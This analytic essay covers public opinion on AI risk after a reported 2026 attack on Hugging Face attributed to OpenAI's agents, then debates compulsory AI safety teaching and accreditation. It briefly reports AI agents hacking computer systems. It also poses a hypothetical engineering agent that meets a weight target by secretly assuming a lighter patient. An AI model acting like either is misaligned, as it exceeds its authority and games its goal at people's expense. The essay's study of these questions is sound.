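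General attitudes to AI changed little after the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Quinnipiac polled before and after the disclosure and found little change. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, 36% of Americans in August and 39% in September said AI was having a negative impact on society. The September figure was the highest since the question began in March, but a three-point change in a poll of this size could be chance. Both polls also came after the disclosure, so they don't give a before-and-after comparison.

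Beliefs about specific dangers may have changed more. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. OpenAI's agents had hacked computer systems that summer, but without an earlier result for the same question, it's impossible to say how many people already saw a high risk of hacking in June.

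Experiments can show whether coverage changes beliefs, because the researchers decide who reads what. Hoes and Gilardi ran three in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. One group read five stories about existential risks, another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none.

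The stories about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is good evidence that coverage can change what people believe, at least immediately afterwards. However, participants had to read the stories, whereas people at home can skip them.

### Why concern seldom becomes a priority

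*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that in late October 2026, after a summer of news about AI agents, American voters' main priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, found similar priorities in June 2025 when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

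Seismic then worked with Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to test messages for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, a month after the book came out, they showed these to 1,063 Americans in an online survey. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked as the most compelling, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

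According to the paper, this shows which messages would "mobilise" people, for example to sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants didn't have to do either. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So although jobs were the most compelling theme, concern about them may not lead to much political action.

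The method also shows only how the messages compare with one another. One theme would have come last whether all 18 messages would persuade most people to sign a petition or none would persuade anyone.

A theme's results also depend heavily on its three messages. Mental health did badly mainly because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, so people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might have done better too, but the theme scored low in most groups, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole result. Existential risk came fourth out of six among 18-to-24-year-olds, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

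The paper offers three explanations for the low scores. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, which the paper credits with mobilising the public. The paper responds that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If this is right, a real AI disaster could make loss of control easier to imagine. The Hugging Face attack may not have done this, because a break-in at a software company is remote from most people's lives.

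AI data centres have become a political issue. According to Ortutay and Sanders, they have played a prominent part in major races before the midterms. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones. Unlike people worried about extinction, residents near a data centre can hear it, and they have a specific decision to oppose and a local politician to blame.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* therefore recommends starting with everyday harms. If a teenager's death leads lawmakers to require safety tests before a chatbot's release, tests under the same requirement could later detect more dangerous behaviour. The authors accept that this might not happen. Lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm parents without giving anyone the power to inspect advanced systems.

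### Pressure on companies and lawmakers

Warnings can reach people in power without first changing public opinion. *Big bang, low bar* describes how existential risk from AI came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. Yet YouGov's polls that year show no rise in public concern. The statement may have contributed, since leaders could easily see that eminent scientists had signed it. But governments also had ChatGPT to think about, so the timing doesn't show how much the statement mattered.

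*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is less hopeful about the effects of the public's lack of interest. When voters give an issue low priority, politicians and organised interests decide what happens, and in the US technology companies have powerful lobbyists. Politicians who act on a warning without public pressure can also drop it without political consequences.

In September 2026, some of the pressure came from inside the companies. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) says warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted Amodei's essay. Amodei may have had other reasons, such as the summer's attacks, and an outside news site is not the best authority on his motives. If Blaze Media is right, employees influenced their chief executive before the public had much chance to.

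As of September, public debate had changed what executives said and promised, but it had not produced a federal law. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, but President Donald Trump rejected the idea, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology executives at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

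### Whether stories about extinction distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" while AI poses risks today. The argument behind it, usually called the distraction hypothesis, is that attention is limited, so discussing extinction takes attention away from problems such as biased hiring software or faked pornography.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this hypothesis with the same experiments by checking whether people who read about catastrophe then rated present harms as less likely or less serious. In the first experiment, these readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms (by 0.18 on a five-point scale). The third experiment found a smaller rise of 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

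One result did suggest that the existential stories distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the same correction. When Hoes and Gilardi asked again in the third experiment, the rating was higher by a negligible 0.11 points. The statistics they report imply that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so if the stories do distract people, the effect is small.

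In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The researchers also recorded whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, which would be some evidence of whether people act, but the article reports only how they rated the risks.

The experiments don't show whether institutions get distracted. A person can worry about two things at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget can't spend the same money on both loss-of-control research and bias research. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this distinction between people and institutions. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.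 To test that claim, researchers would have to track grants, committee hearings and staff over time.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a more elaborate version of the hypothesis, in which talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. The paper suggests that the first step may reverse cause and effect. ChatGPT's success brought in money, and the faster development that followed made people more worried about extinction. It also isn't obvious that investment distracts from present harms, because companies with a lot of money at stake have a reason to care about harms that damage their brand. The paper finds that their recent statements show such concern.

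The paper takes another version more seriously, in which technology executives use their prominence to argue against regulation and for self-regulation. That could draw attention away from present harms. But executives could make the same case without mentioning extinction, so this version still needs evidence that talk of existential risk gave them their influence.

### Whether concern is splitting along party lines

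If people come to see worry about AI as one party's position, the other party's supporters may dismiss it without considering the arguments. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

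Most other polls from autumn 2026 also show a gap, but its size varies a lot. The table compares four of them, including the poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Politico grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, and the others grouped them by party.

| Poll | View | Left or Democrats (%) | Right or Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
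| Politico, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | There is a significant risk that it will | 26 | 17 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Development should pause | 58 | 44 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 29 |
| AP-NORC, published in October | AI is developing too fast | about 75 | about 50 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 40 | 24 |
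| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of greater economic inequality | 66 | 36 |

Blaze Media presented the Politico poll as a sign that the left and the right have the same fear. Similar shares of each side are almost certain of disaster, but adding those who see a significant risk brings the totals to 43% on the left and 34% on the right.

Two studies found little sign of a divide. CBS News reported from its 16–18 September poll that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. In autumn 2025 Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies online, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Inequality also has the widest gap in the table, so studies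 may find more or less polarisation depending on which risks they include.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans may have grown since Clearer Thinking's study, but it probably didn't begin with the incidents of summer 2026. In a YouGov survey about technology in general from before that summer, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

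Republicans may be following Trump, who favours rapid development, or they may have opposed a slowdown anyway, since Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China. The polls can't separate these explanations. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, doesn't fit the partisan pattern, because he has called for federal action on AI, as has Bernie Sanders.

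Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how fast to develop AI than about whether people should stay in control of it. Most people in both parties told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. A law requiring safety tests might therefore win support from both parties more easily than one halting development.

### Whether warnings attract or alienate researchers

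Some people think that prominent warnings made loss of control a respectable subject. A young researcher who raises the risk of extinction at a conference may feel less foolish if famous scientists have signed a statement about it. This idea has some support, since the forecasters in the eight-week debate expected their peers' opinions to influence their own, and machine-learning researchers preferred introductions to AI safety by others in their field.

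It is harder to show that the statement had this effect. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median estimate for an outcome like extinction was no higher five months after the statement than in 2016, and opinion had shifted only modestly by December 2024. But these surveys collected anonymous forecasts, and respectability affects what people say in front of colleagues. A researcher could have put the risk at 5% all along and only felt able to say so after 2023.

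Researchers did speak publicly in September 2026. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Hubinger echoed Coxon's warning under his own name. Hubinger already worked on alignment, though, so his example is weak evidence about researchers in other fields.

The opposite view is that researchers are put off by extreme claims and by labels such as "doomer", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate, which may be alienating the public and keeping people from taking part. One of their respondents said they worried about what armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations" would do with much simpler AI, not about a rogue superintelligence.

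In one survey, slightly more researchers named hype as their greatest worry than named existential risk. This isn't evidence that warnings drove anyone away, because the hype category covered exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated threats, and someone can find a debate exaggerated without losing interest in safety.

The complaint is also older than the 2023 statement. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports on interviews from 2022 with experts, many of whom disliked the usual stories about AI. One pointed out that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

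The way people define AI safety may discourage researchers more than any single warning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define it as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. Under the narrow definition, a researcher who studies why a medical system fails on darker skin doesn't work on AI safety, so she may ignore a safety workshop where her methods would be useful. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry about the same kind of exclusion.

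Recruitment could make this worse. In 2023 *The Washington Post* published an article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". *Big bang, low bar* reports that the article quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Those are opinions, but the links to effective altruism in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate and in Gates and Burns's ratings are consistent with a narrow recruiting network. Neither study counted how many safety researchers entered the field through such a network or by another route.

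Field's experiment comes closest to directly testing whether dramatic claims alienate experts. Some experts read Aschenbrenner's scenario and others read the magazine article, but the passages had no clearly different effects. A strong backlash should have made those who read the scenario more dismissive, though the experiment was small enough to have missed a moderate one. It also didn't test labels such as "doomer", or whether anyone later turned down safety work.

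Both sides could be right about different researchers. The same statement might irritate a researcher who has spent ten years studying biased algorithms but encourage a worried PhD student to speak up. A survey that reported only the average opinion would then show almost no change.

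## Arguments for and against compulsory safety teaching

Students who choose a course on AI risk have probably thought about the subject already, so a university that wants other students to learn about it might make safety teaching compulsory. The requirement could range from one lecture on privacy for programmers to a whole term on loss of control for all chemistry students.

### What exactly would be compulsory

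Anyone who proposes compulsory safety teaching has to decide:

- who must take it (computing students, all engineering students, or science students as well);
- how much they must take (a lecture, a module of a few hours inside another course, or a course of its own);
- what it covers (harms that AI already causes, technical methods for making systems safer, or the possible loss of human control).

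One choice from each line gives 27 versions, and courses that mix topics add more.

Existing proposals differ in what they would teach and to whom. Jumadinova (2025), in *Society Needs Higher Education to Train Ethical Technologists*, wants ethics in every computing course, with examples such as data privacy and facial recognition. One contributor to *Blue Sky Ideas in Artificial Intelligence Education* (2017) wanted AI students to learn to give verifiable guarantees about their systems' behavior. VandeHei (2026), in *A new college course proposal, "Living AI"*, wants every college student to take an AI course every semester. The University of Dayton in Ohio already requires all first-year students to take two AI courses, one on fundamentals and one on human dignity (K99.1 FM, *University of Dayton to require AI courses for first-year students*). None of the four lists loss of control as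 a required topic.

People rarely argue for compulsory teaching of AI safety as distinct from ethics or AI literacy. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) called for AI curricula at all levels to spend significant time on ethical issues, including safety and control. That would not affect students who take no AI course. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) went further and expected commitments on safety to become part of the training of engineers, data scientists and designers, as qualifications for running advanced AI systems.

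Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, come closest to arguing for compulsory teaching of safety itself. They call AI safety education a "core competency" and separate it from ethics, which they say concerns values, norms and effects on society. They use "safety education" to mean learning to recognise common failures, plan simple tests for them and propose remedies. But their course, at a Japanese science and engineering university, is a graduate elective that 35 students took in 2024.

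An argument for one version of compulsory safety teaching may not support another. Data breaches are a good reason to teach programmers about privacy law, as Jumadinova suggests, but not a reason to teach a chemist why an AI system might resist being switched off. *Why the humanities belong in the IITs*, an Indian Express article by a philosopher at an Indian engineering institute, argues only that a technological university should do more than train engineers, not that engineers need the humanities to practise engineering. That argument may justify a compulsory philosophy course, but it doesn't show that an engineer who never took one is unsafe.

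Some arguments also apply to more people than their supporters may intend. "AI concerns everybody", says Sonja Schmer-Galunder, a professor of AI and ethics, in Higher Ed Dive's *Colleges ramp up offerings to teach students to be AI ethicists*. If so, historians and nurses need the teaching too, and requiring it only in science and engineering needs a different argument.

### Four arguments for compulsion

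| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | People who build hazardous systems owe the public competence in the hazards | Computing graduates build such systems | Computing degrees should teach the hazards |
| Reach | Optional courses attract mainly students who are already interested | The other students need the teaching too | The teaching should be compulsory |
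| Use | People can cause harm with AI that someone else built | Many science and engineering graduates will use AI at work | Their degrees should cover its hazards |
| Vocabulary | Researchers need shared terms to work together on safety | Many lack them and could learn them as students | Degrees should introduce the terms early |

Beth Mynatt, dean of computing at Northeastern University in Boston, argues from duty. In *Computer science students must be taught to consider social effects*, she explains that all students in her college recite an "Oath for Computing". The oath, modelled on the Hippocratic oath, says that computing knowledge brings a responsibility to serve society.

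Civil engineering supports that duty by holding a named professional responsible for the work. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) notes that computing has no widely accepted equivalent, and that this matters more as AI-written code enters safety-critical systems. For many programmers, a degree may therefore be the only time anyone checks what they know about hazards. But compulsory safety teaching in degrees would not reach people who become programmers without one.

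The same paper suggests that formal verification could take over part of the professional's role. This means proving, in a way a computer can check, that code meets its specification. But the proof doesn't show that the specification is a good one. A program that ranks job applicants could follow its rules perfectly and still be unfair, so someone has to know enough to question the rules.

The weaker premise is that computing graduates build hazardous systems. Many of them will maintain software such as payroll systems, so the argument best supports a requirement for students who specialise in AI. A supporter of requiring it for all computing students could reply that nobody knows which 19-year-olds will later work at an AI company.

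The Harvard event on extinction risk gives some support to the argument about reach, because most of the audience arrived already worried. But that was a public talk, and students may choose courses for other reasons, such as a convenient timetable. Geller (2026), in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, reports that student interest in AI safety is growing rapidly, so electives may now reach more people, though this growth is little evidence about the students who don't take them.

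Adding safety to existing AI courses wouldn't reach every computing student either. In 2024, the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, surveyed large departments. Of the 56 that replied, 60% did not require an AI course for a general computing degree (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025, *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education*).

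Scientists and engineers who use AI but don't build it can also cause harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) expects future engineers to work with AI agents that coordinate simulations, databases and design software over many steps. Suppose Leila asks such an agent to make a bracket for a hospital bed lighter. The agent meets the target by assuming a lighter patient, and Leila signs off the design.

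She needs to know how to limit what the agent can change and how to check its assumptions. A theory of superintelligence wouldn't help her much. Her case therefore supports including a short module on checking and supervising AI in every engineering degree.

The argument about vocabulary comes from Tan and colleagues, who observe that students encounter generative AI long before the idea of AI safety. They call shared terms and a basic habit of testing "a first-order educational need". Field's survey suggests that many researchers do not learn the terms later.

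A specialist degree could meet part of this need without compelling anyone to study safety. The University of Florida is developing a two-year master's in AI safety and wants to give technologists a vocabulary they share with lawyers and social scientists. But specialists still have to talk to people outside their field. A safety researcher may want to warn a robotics team about reward misspecification, which means rewarding a system for something other than what its designers wanted. She can do this more quickly if the team knows the term, but she could also explain it in a sentence.

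### The timetable is full

A new compulsory course has to replace existing material or make the degree longer. The 202 experts who joined the Computing Research Association's discussions on AI education also described updating curricula as a heavy burden, and adding safety would increase it.

The best reply is that safety can be taught within existing courses. The University of Michigan's *Modules to Introduce Social Issues into the Foundational Engineering Courses* describes one-hour modules that Cynthia Finelli created for an introductory circuits course, which more than 700 students take each year. One such module would take up 2.5% of a course with 40 hours of classes. *AI Impacts on Post-Secondary Tech Education* (Grosz, 2026) suggests questions that fit into technical lectures. For example, a machine-learning class can discuss which measure of fairness to prefer when the measures conflict.

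*Now's the Time* (Sekharan and Thiruvathukal, 2026) proposes reorganising the whole degree around systems and engineering, with programming, data structures and algorithms as building blocks. Students might then learn about testing by testing an AI system, and safety would take little extra time. But a department that struggles to add one module will find it much harder to redesign the whole degree.

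Embedded teaching may also be more effective. Mynatt says in *Times Higher Education* that stand-alone courses do not help students understand technical trade-offs. However, *How to Become an Ethical Engineer*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, quotes an expert who complains that the ethical problems in embedded modules are often purely technical. For example, a circuits lecturer with only an hour for ethics may well choose a problem with a numerical answer.

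This reply therefore works for teaching present harms and technical methods in small amounts. It doesn't make room for a full course, and covering loss of control seriously is hard in a one-hour class on circuits.

### The content dates quickly

Chen Zhao, who teaches computer science at Baylor University in Texas, worries that what his students learn is already out of date. He says important papers appear so fast that even researchers struggle to keep up (Siatkowski, 2026, *AI is moving fast. Can education keep up?*). Safety lessons may go out of date especially fast. For example, a lecturer who taught the *International AI Safety Report*'s judgement on loss of control early in 2026 would have had to revisit it after the Hugging Face attack in July.

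VandeHei proposes updating the course constantly and using each week's AI news to start debates. Such debates suit questions like who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake. But lecturers would have to rewrite their material every term, and students who follow the news closely may learn a lot about current models without learning much that stays useful.

A better reply is that courses can teach what changes slowly. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) sets out a course that examines whether each safety problem, and each remedy, gets better or worse as AI systems grow larger. The course also looks for lessons in aviation and computer security. Students who learn to ask these questions can apply them to systems that don't exist yet. A 2017 contribution to *Blue Sky Ideas* recommended giving requirements and guarantees as much weight as error rates, and that advice is no less useful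 now.

This works less well for loss of control, because researchers disagree about basic questions such as whether advanced AI will have goals of its own. Waiting for them to agree would mean teaching nothing about loss of control for years, perhaps the years when such teaching matters most.

### A contested view may pass for fact

A compulsory course gives a lecturer power over students who did not choose to take it and need to pass. If the lecturer is sure that AI will probably kill everyone, or that this idea is nonsense, students may learn to repeat that view.

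*What COLLEGE Got Wrong About Plato*, a student's article in The Stanford Review, argues that a first-year course on liberal education at Stanford exaggerates technology's dangers and has an "anti-tech agenda". In one class, students voted on where AI belongs in Plato's story of prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality. Most chose the shadows, while the author chose the light outside.

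The vote doesn't show that the course changed anyone's mind, because many young Americans are wary of AI and some of the students may have arrived with that view. Students who avoid a biased course at university can still get one from an employer. The author had first met Plato's story on a fellowship at the technology company Palantir, where the shadows represented university education and the light represented work experience.

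A lecturer who only wants to report what experts think would still give students a misleading picture if she cited either AI Impacts' surveys or the University College London survey alone. In AI Impacts' surveys, many researchers see a substantial chance of extinction or a similar disaster. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the University College London survey that researchers are not especially concerned about that threat. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers think AI Impacts' funding from the effective altruism movement may have influenced how it frames its questions. AI Impacts' Katja Grace replies that at least one survey should find out whether researchers see an existential risk.

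Some safety teachers seem to treat disagreement as a fault to correct. *Failure modes of teaching AI safety*, written by someone who has taught the subject, lists as one problem that students hint that AI ethics matters more than alignment. It suggests showing them that ethical problems are a form of misalignment. That may be a fair point in a discussion, but a student could understand alignment and still think biased software deserves more attention. If her grade depended on accepting the teacher's answer, the course would be indoctrination.

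### Whether teaching the disagreement would be fair

The natural reply is to teach the dispute itself. Students would read people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't, and would be graded on how well they understand both views.

Someone still has to choose the readings for a safety course. Under the post *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, commenters argue about which critics of AI risk belong on the syllabus. One defends including Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, because he is influential and represents the public debate. Another thinks the interesting discussions begin only once people accept that a serious risk is at least possible. A course built on the second view would contain plenty of argument but leave out everyone who rejects that possibility.

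The material that opens a lesson can also shape what students take from it. *Lesson plan exploring existential risk and AI* (Michaelsen, 2025) aims to develop critical thinking, but it begins with a close reading of a newspaper article that compares AI with the first nuclear test. Students can question every sentence in the article and still think the comparison is the natural place to start. Including a sceptic's article in the same lesson would make the exercise fairer.

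In the eight-week debate between forecasters, each side could summarise the other's case well, which suggests that people can learn both sides of a disagreement accurately. A course could apply the same test by asking students to state a view in a way its supporters would recognise, without marking them on which side they take. To reduce bias in the reading list, a lecturer could let a critic of AI risk arguments choose half of it.

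But the forecasters were motivated adults who had eight weeks. In a single lecture, a student may learn only that some experts worry and others don't. Teaching loss of control fairly therefore takes more time than the smallest versions of the proposal allow. Leaving the topic out isn't neutral, because students may conclude that nobody serious worries about it.

A safety course can teach some points without giving two sides, such as that chatbots invent facts and that attackers can hide instructions in text an AI system reads. Presenting these as open questions would mislead students as much as presenting a forecast of extinction as fact.

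### Compulsion breeds box-ticking

If a safety course is compulsory, both students and universities may do the minimum. *Failure modes of teaching AI safety* warns that a finished course can become "just another letter on your transcript". Sengupta, in *Who will reinvent education for the AI age?*, sees a similar temptation for institutions to add an impressive-sounding AI course and declare themselves ready for the future. An oath that every student recites could easily become a formality too.

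The culture of a degree may also undo what a course teaches. In a 2013 study described by Giving Compass, Erin Cech followed 326 engineering students at four universities and found that their commitment to public welfare fell during their studies. The study did not compare them with students in other subjects, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to engineering.

Universities also make mathematics compulsory, but few engineering students consider it a formality, because they have to solve problems to pass and need the results in later courses. The best reply to this objection is to assess safety in the same way. In Tan and colleagues' course, half the marks come from a final project in which each team plans how to test an AI system for risks and proposes remedies. Higher Ed Dive reports that some ethics programmes make students build an AI tool and then audit it. Students can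 still do such projects carelessly, but they are harder to fake than an essay about responsibility.

Large projects take a lot of marking, so this reply is more convincing for a course of 35 volunteers than for a compulsory course of 700 students.

### Few people can teach it

In the Computing Research Association's survey, 95% of the departments that replied named a shortage of available teachers as the main obstacle to offering more AI courses. The survey was about AI in general, and people who can teach AI safety are presumably scarcer still. It covered only departments that award many computing degrees, and the experts in the association's discussions thought smaller institutions had greater difficulties.

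Free materials could help a lecturer who has never studied safety to teach an introductory module. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is available as an online textbook and a shorter online course, and Grosz says plenty of teaching material on computing ethics already exists. Lecturers would still need time to prepare the module, however, and Finelli's project found that lack of time is one of the problems engineering lecturers face.

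Relying on outside material also makes it harder to teach contested views fairly. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. His book may be balanced, but if hundreds of inexperienced lecturers depended on it, a very large number of students would learn one organisation's view of the field. Guest speakers can skew a course the other way. Boaz Barak, who taught a course on AI safety, said he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI. In a comment on Barak's *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Aaron Scher recommended sending unsolicited invitations, since people in AI safety often accept them.

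Universities could begin with small modules and train their own staff before requiring a full course. If a deadline forced them to offer the course before they had trained teachers, the result would probably be the box-ticking that critics expect.

### Employers' incentives matter more

A graduate who knows a system is unsafe may still help release it if her bonus depends on the launch. An opinion piece in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, says that if AI ends the world, human greed will be to blame (*UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that*, 2026). If that is right, regulating companies may do more good than teaching students about safety.

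The University of Queensland (2026) article on Australia's AI safety gap calls for compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. It also says that campaigns about AI's benefits won't persuade people to adopt AI. The article supports regulation, but it isn't an argument against safety courses, because teaching engineers about hazards is very different from running such campaigns.

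A reader of Times Higher Education put the objection to Mynatt more directly, writing that a university can do little if graduates ignore what it taught them once they are at work. The reader suggested professional registration, as in medicine, where a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

The best reply is that people have to understand hazards to apply rules well. An auditor has to know what to look for, and an employee can't report a danger she doesn't recognise. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* links safety training to formal ways for developers to object before a system causes harm. In *The Engineer Does Not Bow*, Riley and Svihla (2026) criticise engineering education that teaches compliance. Their title comes from a creed German engineers adopted in 1950, which said an engineer does not bow to those who disregard human rights.

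Both sides can cite Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over concerns about self-improving AI. He recognised a danger and acted on it, as supporters of compulsory teaching would hope. But he had already worked at two leading AI companies, so he hardly needed a course, and his departure didn't by itself change how Anthropic builds AI.

This reply also supports only part of the proposal, because a country could train a few thousand auditors and inspectors without requiring anything of other students. To justify teaching everyone, supporters have to show that ordinary engineers will notice problems that specialists miss. Leila, who sees the bracket before any auditor does, is a plausible example.

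### Which premises evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about values. No survey can show whether people who build hazardous systems have a duty to the public to be competent, or how much of a chemistry student's degree a university may devote to a danger she thinks is remote. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether a small chance of extinction deserves more teaching time than fraud that is almost certain to happen.

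Other premises are empirical, and researchers could test them.

| Premise | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Electives reach mainly students who are already interested | Survey all students before they choose courses, then compare those who enrol with those who don't |
| Teaching about hazards makes graduates' work safer | Give the teaching to students chosen at random and examine their later projects |
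| Compulsion breeds box-ticking | Run the same course as an elective and as a requirement, and compare what students can do a year later |
| Teaching the disagreement doesn't push students to one side | Assign students at random to lecturers with opposite views and compare their opinions afterwards |
| Employers' incentives outweigh knowledge | Compare graduates with similar training at companies with different rules |

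Some supporters also assume that teaching would make students more worried about AI. *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025) found that school pupils who felt less competent with AI reported more concerns about it. Teaching might therefore reassure students instead, although the study measured confidence rather than knowledge. Supporters who want graduates to recognise and prevent failures don't need this assumption, because students can get better at both while worrying less.

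## How safety becomes a required part of a degree

A university can make its own students study safety, but a requirement that covers many universities usually comes from accreditation, in which an outside body formally approves a degree only if it teaches certain things. In the US, ABET accredits engineering and computing degrees. After a fatal explosion at a chemical plant in 2007, it required every accredited chemical engineering degree to teach the hazards of chemical processes. Supporters of compulsory AI safety teaching could seek a similar requirement, although computing departments have less reason to care about accreditation.

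### From a guideline to a course

A new topic usually takes four steps to get into an accredited engineering degree in the US.

| Step | Who takes it | Binding or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on what students should learn | Professional societies | Advice |
| Turn some of the guidance into criteria | The accreditor, working with a professional society | Binding on any degree that seeks accreditation |
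| Match courses to the criteria | The department | It must cover the topic but can choose how |
| Check the match | Reviewers who visit the department | They apply the criteria but use their judgement |

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, include general criteria for every engineering degree and programme criteria for particular kinds, such as chemical or civil engineering. The general criteria list seven things that students must be able to do by graduation, including designing solutions "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare" and recognising ethical and professional responsibilities. The programme criteria add topics specific to each kind of degree. A professional society leads the work on each set, such as the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) for chemical engineering.

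Departments have a lot of freedom in how they meet the criteria, because ABET specifies subject areas rather than courses. One department might teach public safety through a bridge design and another through a robot arm. A department could already count teaching AI safety towards the general criteria, but it could also meet them without ever mentioning AI.

ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* makes a department responsible for "demonstrating clearly" that it meets the criteria. The department must also document how it assesses what students have learned and use the results to improve the degree. Much of a review therefore concerns evidence the department has gathered about itself.

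Reviewers also have some freedom. AIChE's (2024) guidance for reviewers of chemical engineering degrees aims to make sure that standards are met "while avoiding strict, narrow interpretations". This protects departments from petty objections, but may also make it hard to fail a degree that covers a required topic thinly.

Changing the criteria takes about two years. In October 2025 ABET's engineering delegates put three proposed changes out for comment until 15 June 2026. None of them mentions AI. The delegates were due to decide on the final wording in autumn 2026, and reviewers would first apply it in 2027–28. If a society proposed a clause on AI safety in autumn 2026 and it followed the same timetable, reviewers would first apply it in 2028–29.

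### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. On 19 December 2007, a reaction there produced heat faster than the cooling system could remove it. Temperature and pressure rose until the reactor burst and its contents exploded. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2012), the blast killed four employees and injured 32 other people, 28 of whom worked at nearby businesses.

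The CSB, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the plant's cooling and pressure-relief systems were inadequate. It also found that the owners had no earlier experience with this kind of chemistry, although one was a chemist and the other a chemical engineer. *CSB Recommendations From the T2 Laboratories Inc. Investigation* reports that most US bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering did not specifically teach students to recognise or manage reactive hazards, the dangers of chemical reactions that can run out of control.

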